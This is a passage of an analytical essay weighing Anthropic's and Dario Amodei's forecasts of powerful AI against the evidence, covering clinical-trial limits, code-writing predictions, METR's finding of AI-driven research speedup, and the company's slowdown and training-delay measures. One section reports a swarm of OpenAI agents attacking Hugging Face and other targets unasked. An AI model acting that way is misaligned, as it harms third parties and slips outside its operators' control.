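Most criticism from biologists goes in the other direction. *Levers for Biological Progress*, an Asimov Press essay, points out that even *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, has hundreds of genes with unknown functions. Faster experiments and better measuring tools would fix this, and the essay notes that Amodei agrees. Transformer's *Why AI Won't Cure Cancer Anytime Soon* adds that breast cancer sends chemical signals to other organs before any tumor cell spreads. Simulations and cells in a dish can't capture this, so researchers still need living animals.

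New drugs also need clinical trials, which test them on people. Amodei argues that these are slow mostly because the typical drug barely works, and a small benefit is hard to tell from chance. The size of a trial does depend heavily on this. By a standard rule of thumb, each of the two groups needs about

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

people, where *p* is the average share of participants who suffer the outcome, such as a broken bone, and *d* is the difference between the groups. Suppose 3% of untreated patients break a bone during a trial. To detect a drug that prevents a fifth of these fractures, researchers need about 23,000 participants in total. For one that prevents three-fifths, they need about 2,000. Amodei's best real example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months.

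Dario Amodei speculated in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year. Teslo (2026) replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But doctors still have to recruit patients, regulators have to approve the study, and some side effects take years to appear.

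Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is Teslo's main example. Researchers can predict unusually well whether a drug for it will work, because tests on one kind of rat match the results in people. Almost 84% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. But fractures are rare, so these trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Despite the better predictions, the disease is unattractive to investors, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

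This is good evidence that a trial can be long even when the drug is likely to succeed. It is weaker evidence about the drugs Amodei has in mind, because a drug can be almost certain to work and still work only slightly better than the existing treatment. By the formula above, a much more effective drug could be tested on far fewer people, or possibly in a shorter trial with the same number of people. The trial would still have to last at least as long as the drug takes to strengthen bone.

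Researchers can sometimes save time by measuring an early sign of success, known as a surrogate endpoint. In osteoporosis, they could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. But getting regulators to accept bone density took 12 years, longer than Amodei's entire compressed century. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, poor funding and a slow approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability. Amodei thinks research on aging will also need reliable surrogate endpoints, and concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan without being able to confirm it within the compressed century.

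Slow trials also affect which diseases get attention. Regulators accept early measures in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but about half for solid tumors. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. AI could therefore bring rapid progress against some diseases and very little against others, even if it were equally good at designing drugs for all of them.

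Another problem is that AI needs data from people to predict what will work in people, but most AI systems used in drug development learn mainly from cells and animals. Early trials could supply better data, but only as fast as doctors can run them. Amodei hopes that AI will develop better cell and animal models, reducing the number of attempts needed. That may well happen, but someone would have to compare the new models with human results before trusting them.

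Teslo thinks AI has so far helped trials mainly in small ways, by drafting documents, choosing sites and matching patients to studies. Changing the rules might save more time. In Australia, most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but not from the national regulator, and people in the industry estimate that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. Amodei also considers much of the bureaucracy unnecessary. The two disagree mainly about whether better drugs would speed up trials much without such reforms.

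### One threshold or several

The starting date for Amodei's forecast is hard to set because AI is meeting the six parts of his definition at different times. AI reached the required speed before he wrote the essay, and one company could probably run enough copies today. It can prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but it still struggles to judge an argument or plan useful research.

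Machines have long been better than people at some things. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper, discusses Deep Blue, a computer that could beat people at chess but could not use that ability for anything else. Today's models are far more general, but their strengths and weaknesses still differ from a person's. Someone who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly write a readable account of the proof, but an AI that could prove it might not be able to. The essay's image of a "country of geniuses" can therefore mislead readers into assuming that an AI with one extraordinary ability also has all the ordinary ones.

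Amodei's wording allows for some unevenness, since the AI has to be smarter only in "most" relevant fields. He also writes that when AI can do 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and people concentrate on it. In his 2026 essay, he argues that the gaps will not last, because models have improved steadily at nearly every mental skill that researchers can measure. But this evidence is weakest for research judgment and literary quality, which are among the hardest to measure.

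The order in which AI gains these abilities matters more than the exact definition of powerful AI. The compressed century in biology depends on an AI that can choose a good question, direct a laboratory and learn from a confusing result. If AI learns to do that several years after it has surpassed every mathematician, the five to ten years for medicine start only then, not with the proofs of 2026. The compressed century in mathematics may already have begun, because mathematics needs no laboratory, patients or regulators.

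## Anthropic's dated forecasts and their record

Anthropic's leaders have predicted when powerful AI will arrive since 2024, nearly always with a hedge. Most of the forecasts that have come due are about code, and even at Anthropic they came true most of a year late, if at all. The company once expected powerful AI by early 2027, which is now months away, and AI still doesn't meet part of the definition. But AI sped up Anthropic's research in 2026 by more than a well-informed skeptic had predicted.

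### From "could" to "expect"

In his October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. He gave no latest date, so a late arrival cannot prove the forecast wrong.

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent a more official forecast to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. The company wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The letter's definition was easier to meet than the essay's, because the AI only had to match Nobel Prize winners and did not have to run in millions of copies. Elsewhere in the letter, Anthropic stated without hedging that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

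In its blog post about the letter, Anthropic made a stronger claim: "We expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." In the letter, it had written only that they "could" emerge, and had included all of 2027. Anthropic attributed the blog post's forecast to Amodei's essay, which contains no such expectation.

Four days after the letter, Amodei said he was "70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any remote work in two, three or "maybe four years" (official transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He did not say whether that probability applied to two years or four. In another statement, he wrote that such AI would come "almost certainly no later than 2030".

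By January 2026, Amodei saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. He thought AI might also be one to two years from building its own successor without help. He presented the one-to-two-year estimate as a repetition of the 2024 essay, but 15 months had passed, so it now meant 2027 or 2028 instead of 2026.

Amodei gave his clearest probabilities in a February interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at 90% and had a "50/50" hunch that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. He assigned about half of the remaining 10% to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and the other half to the possibility that AI never fully masters work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel. He also remembered his 2024 essay as firmer than it was, saying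 it had predicted powerful AI "in 2026, maybe 2027", though he called the prediction a hunch that could be off by a year or two.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, agreed that one of Amodei's earlier predictions had come true. About three years before, Amodei had predicted that by now it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel had assumed that such a model would also automate much of white-collar work, which had not happened.

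### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Amodei made his best-known forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, in answer to a question about jobs. He thought AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months", or between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it.

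Later accounts changed the details. Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei correctly, but its photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast. In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that he had predicted 90% within six months and that this was "absolutely true" at Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". On the podcast in February, he gave the right range but said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, rather than eleven. That error would move the deadline to as late as December 2025.

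Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research checked the claim at the time. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimates that Claude was writing about half of the lines Anthropic added to its shared code, and 90% only on a minority of teams. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if you also counted scripts that people run once and throw away. Greenblatt expected Anthropic to reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after the forecast.

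In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic later counted more carefully and got lower figures, more than 80% in May and more than 90% in September. By that count, Claude passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, or somewhat earlier if the May figure was an undercount, as Anthropic believes, whereas Amodei had predicted six months at most. The company as a whole also does not seem to have reached "essentially all" by March 2026, though Amodei had said only that this "may" happen.

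The forecast did worse for code in general. Amodei was talking about the future of programmers everywhere, not just at Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers build a coding agent and use it all day, so they should have been among the first to reach 90%. If they missed the deadline, most other companies almost certainly did too. By February, Amodei claimed only that the forecast had come true "at least at some places".

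At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a much more demanding forecast. Fortune reported that he thought the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering, which includes testing, planning and other work besides writing code. The twelve months end in January 2027. In July, Claude still did none of Anthropic's research and development entirely on its own, so it looks out of reach for AI to handle all of software engineering by that deadline, although it might handle most of it.

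### Was the March 2026 prediction a retreat?

The two-year window in Anthropic's March 2026 prediction ends about a year after the date in the 2025 blog post. The prediction is also vaguer, because it refers to "far more dramatic progress" without specifying anything like the four properties that Anthropic listed for the White House. Neither document gives a probability.

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a particular kind of AI would arrive, and in 2026 it predicted how much AI would improve. Both predictions could be true, and Anthropic did not withdraw the first when it made the second.

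The letter's passage on national security is a closer match for the March prediction. In it, Anthropic anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years. In 2026, Anthropic made a bolder prediction of "far more" dramatic progress within two years.

Amodei did retreat in his own statements. In March 2025, his company expected powerful AI by early 2027. In February 2026, he gave about even odds that it would arrive within one to three years, which puts the middle of his forecast between early 2028 and early 2029. The March 2026 announcement did not mention this delay of one or two years.

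### Forecasts since March 2026

In May, two months after Anthropic announced that he would lead the Institute, Clark (2026) estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was a 60% chance that a leading model would be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. If the 30% means by the end of 2027 and the other 30 percentage points are spread evenly over 2028, his estimates imply a chance of about 37% by March 2028, so he thought AI would probably not be able to do this within Anthropic's two years.

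He argues that AI can already do most of the engineering. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. AI did less well on PostTrainBench, where it has to improve a small model through further training. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human researchers.

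Clark mainly doubted AI's creativity, because it had not yet produced a major new idea. The autumn's mathematical proofs weaken that doubt, but he had already warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI. He also wrote that if AI can't train its successor by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

Clark made several shorter-term forecasts in a lecture at Oxford the same month. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year* reports that he expected AI to help make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months, and companies run entirely by AI to earn millions of dollars within 18 months. The first forecast will be hard to judge when the 12 months are up, because Nobel committees often wait years to honor a discovery.

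In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". In September he called exponential progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). If AI companies deliberately slowed down, these forecasts could fail even if they were right about the technology.

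| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei: powerful AI "as early as 2026" | None | Late arrival cannot refute it |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, letter: powerful AI "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None, though the range ends in December 2027 | Not yet |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, blog post: powerful AI expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Partly met definition, little time left |
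| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed; Anthropic got there in 2026 |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Apparently not, even at Anthropic |
| 2025 | Amodei: AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in 1–5 years | 2030 | Open; overall unemployment is low |
| January 2026 | Amodei: powerful AI, and AI that builds its successor, possibly 1–2 years away | January 2028 | Open |
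| January 2026 | Amodei: AI may handle most or all software engineering in 6–12 months | January 2027 | "All" looks out of reach |
| February 2026 | Amodei: powerful AI, 50% in 1–3 years and 90% in ten | February 2029 and February 2036 | Open |
| March 2026 | Anthropic: "far more dramatic progress" | March 2028 | Open |
| May 2026 | Clark: 60% chance that AI can train its successor | End of 2028 | Open |
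| May 2026 | Clark: AI-run companies earn millions | November 2027 | Open |
| June 2026 | Amodei: powerful AI likely if scaling laws hold 1–2 more years | June 2028 | Open |

### Greenblatt's milestones

Anthropic gave few intermediate milestones on the way to powerful AI, so outsiders had no good way to check its progress. Greenblatt worked some out in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). He compressed the timeline of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. He gave this outcome a 6% chance and proposed that everyone treat Anthropic's forecast as false if, by July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, other remote science or most remote office jobs.

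To be on schedule in March 2026, AI had to make research engineers 1.8 times as fast and succeed at most tasks that take an engineer a day. Greenblatt assumed that time horizons on real tasks inside a company are about half as long as METR's. By that assumption, METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview becomes eight hours, a full working day. Anthropic announced that model in April, so AI met the requirement for day-long tasks only about a month late. Greenblatt had not expected AI to reach that level until around the end of the year.

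The June milestone was for engineers to work almost three times as fast and for AI to complete most two-week tasks. Kwa's estimate that researchers were producing about 2.5 times as much is close to the predicted speedup, though it measures something slightly different. The task prediction corresponds to a METR horizon of about 160 hours, far beyond what METR's tests could measure at the time.

By September, AI was supposed to do a junior research engineer's job with a little management. AI probably missed this target, since Anthropic had judged in July that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its engineers. Greenblatt's target for October or November was for AI to usually complete huge software projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting an existing compiler from scratch. Claude agents wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, a similar project because the agents had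 something to copy and a computer could check the result, but one success doesn't show that AI usually completes such projects.

The December milestone is the complete automation of research engineering, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests it has happened. AI has therefore stayed fairly close to the schedule on work a computer can check, but has fallen behind on working without human help.

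Greenblatt had also written that if AI kept to the schedule through June, he would put the chance of powerful AI at perhaps 15% by early 2027, up from 6%, and at 25% by mid-2028. These estimates are well below Amodei's, partly because Greenblatt thinks one to four years could pass between the automation of engineering and powerful AI. AI would still have to learn many other kinds of work, and the last few skills in any job may be the hardest to automate. Events in 2026 have not tested this argument.

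### A larger speedup than the skeptic expected

Greenblatt's forecast for the pace of research was less accurate. He expected AI to make engineers about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, so AI alone would have made development about 1.8 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 1).

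Greenblatt had also estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by about 70%. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI made them about 12 times as fast. If both of METR's figures are roughly right, Greenblatt was nearly right about how much progress speeds up when engineers work faster, but underestimated how useful AI would be to them. However, METR's figure that includes models from all developers is only 1.4, and 80% of that acceleration gives about 1.3, the top of his range.

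Amodei also gave a low estimate in February, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He expected the speedup to keep growing smoothly, and the highest future figure he gave as an example was 40%.

### How outside forecasts compare

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others who wrote *AI 2027* now expect full automation of AI research to be possible in 2027, while Clark gave a similar milestone only a 30% chance of happening that year. Ege Erdil is far more skeptical and puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%.

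OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave March 2028 as the company's goal for automated AI research, according to Redwood Research, and acknowledged that the date could be quite wrong. Anthropic's two-year period ends in the same month, but its prediction does not name a specific ability.

AI researchers as a group expected much slower progress in late 2023, when the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey predates useful coding agents, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now. It still helps interpret Anthropic's phrase "far sooner than many think", since powerful AI could arrive in the mid-2030s and be more than a decade ahead of the survey's 50% date.

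## What Anthropic did about its prediction, and how others judged it

Anthropic has acted partly as if it believed its March prediction. In June 2026 it said the world should be able to slow AI down, and by November it had delayed one of its training runs. But the delay is short, and the company is still investing heavily in computing power. Some critics see its warnings as self-promotion, and Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence that would help outsiders judge them.

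### A conditional offer in June

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it gave people more time to deal with the consequences. It wanted the world to have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable models. The company expected to slow or pause its own work, but only if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

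Those conditions are hard to meet. Several well-funded companies in different countries would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides, and then stop on the same terms. Each would also need proof that the others had stopped. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic pointed out that countries had managed to verify arms treaties, but that the verification systems took decades to build. If powerful AI is only a few years away, a pause on these terms would probably come too late.

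A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change who was ahead. In its June statement, it therefore committed to research on verification but not to changing its own pace. In a policy proposal the same month, Anthropic argued that AI was accelerating too quickly for governments to rely on laws that only require companies to describe their safety practices.

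### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, though he expected progress would "still seem fast". His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, whereas in March Anthropic had only asked what should happen if it began. But he used the term more loosely, to include research that people still direct.

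His second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is much more specific than the March 2026 one and can be checked sooner, between March and September 2027.

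In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in slowing down, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone, and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

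Employees across the industry had made a similar appeal. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures on a letter that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. It asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, saw merit in several criticisms of the letter, including that the signatories were naive about China and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Anthropic's answer to the second criticism, given in June, is that a company stopping alone would hand the lead to someone else.

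### The doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the July 2026 version sets two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect its models improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

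In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in an S-1, so the statement deserves more weight than a blog post. But the same legal risk gives companies a reason to mention anything that might go wrong, and "may" does not commit Anthropic to much.

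Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, gave the personal opinion that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR called this "plausible" for the models of mid-July. The policy's wording supports Cotra's conclusion, since it is enough for Anthropic to expect a doubling and for AI to be a plausible cause. METR's central estimate was roughly twice the earlier pace, with AI responsible for most of the gain, which seems to meet both conditions.

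The best argument for Anthropic's more cautious wording is that METR compared recent progress with the overall trend from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger. If the company's fastest earlier period was 20% faster than the trend, for example, METR's 1.9-fold speedup would shrink to about 1.6-fold.

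### The delayed training run

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI, and slow the development of the most capable models. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), this slowdown could include blocking the training or release of a highly capable model if safety had not kept up. Amodei still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

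This time Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to make it behave as intended. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that make models more capable. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

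The delay sets Anthropic back in a close race, but six weeks is only about 6% of the two years in its prediction and far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. 凤凰网's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, adds that Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which should recover some of the lost progress.

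Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap as a sign of how much pressure investors put on AI companies.

If each model took 90 days to build, and work on the next one started only after the wait, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days and slow the company by about 13%. A 60-day wait would slow it by 40%, and a 90-day wait by half, enough to cancel the doubling that METR found. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

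Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, considers both waiting periods too short. According to 凤凰网, Yoon argues that Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement but proposes rules that could still let the industry get dangerously close to it. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

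### Candor or promotion?

The March prediction seems to have attracted little public debate. News coverage such as SiliconANGLE's focused on the new Institute, and commentators argued more about the essays in which Amodei made similar claims. Quartz wrote that his January essay, which the March announcement cited, read partly as "a positioning statement". A more sympathetic review of Amodei's writing, *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that he stokes fear to protect his company's market position. It credits him with taking opposing arguments seriously and admitting where he might be wrong.

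Some skeptics distrusted Anthropic's data but still worried that the company might be right. In a LessWrong thread started by wunan, one contributor suspected that Anthropic's staff had overstated how much AI helped them, but also complained that the company had given very little evidence to rule out an imminent and dramatic speedup of its research.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, instead questions whether the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. If the forecast of far more dramatic progress is right, the case against letting companies that profit from AI set its pace is even stronger.

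Anthropic has a lot to gain from people believing its prediction. Investors will pay more for a company whose product they expect to become far more powerful soon. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record. The forecast may also attract customers and researchers. If every company slowed down equally, the leader could keep its lead. A large company might also find strict safety rules easier to follow than a new competitor would.

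However, the warnings can also hurt Anthropic. They invite regulation of its products, and the November measures took staff and time away from its next model. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading, so he cannot have meant the announcement to help sell them, though earlier news of a delay might have lowered their price. 凤凰网 reports that critics also accuse Anthropic of having lobbied to limit the government's power over AI companies and to block some stricter safety rules. A spokesperson replied that the company's position on regulating AI before it causes harm had changed in recent years.

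Self-interest does not always push Anthropic toward larger claims. A bigger research speedup might impress investors, but it also brings the company closer to its safety threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speedup was "not yet" twofold, while acknowledging in a private report that it might be. If the company only wanted attention, it would have had good reason to make the larger claim publicly.

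We can't tell whether the prediction is true from Anthropic's motives for making it. The company had much the same motives in 2025, when it forecast powerful AI by early 2027, and in 2026, when METR found that its models really were improving faster. A company's commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but not to assume the opposite of what it says.

Anthropic's investment in computing power is also ambiguous. It fits a sincere belief in the forecast, since a company that expects AI to become far more useful should want as many chips as it can get, and safety research needs them too. But it also makes slowing down harder, because investors will expect a return and idle chips earn nothing. AP (2026) drew attention to this tension when it reported METR's finding under a headline that contrasted Anthropic's rapid acceleration with the calls for a slowdown.

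### Evidence the public cannot see

In March, Anthropic promised that the Institute would report candidly on what the company learned from building AI. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog recalled Jack Clark saying that one of his priorities for the year was better data on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. The Institute has since published some of this data, including an estimate that Claude leads 26% of research and development work. But when METR examined the question in more depth, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

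METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers when a conclusion depended on hidden evidence. But it could not always describe what was missing, because a clear description might have revealed something sensitive. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help its competitors move faster. This is consistent with Amodei's call for a slowdown, since publishing a method that speeds up research could speed up the whole industry. A company protecting a commercial advantage would also give this reason. Either motive would lead Anthropic to withhold the details, so it's hard to tell from the redactions which one mattered more.

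Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation at all, and would accept the redactions if they were necessary to get the report. But he also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full report and Anthropic's other evidence. This would largely meet Anthropic's objection, because a congressional committee can study documents without publishing them, although there would be some risk of leaks. Lawmakers could then see why METR attributes most of the speedup to AI and why it found no obvious bottleneck. The public would still have to rely on others to interpret the evidence, but no longer only on evaluators who need Anthropic's permission to see it.
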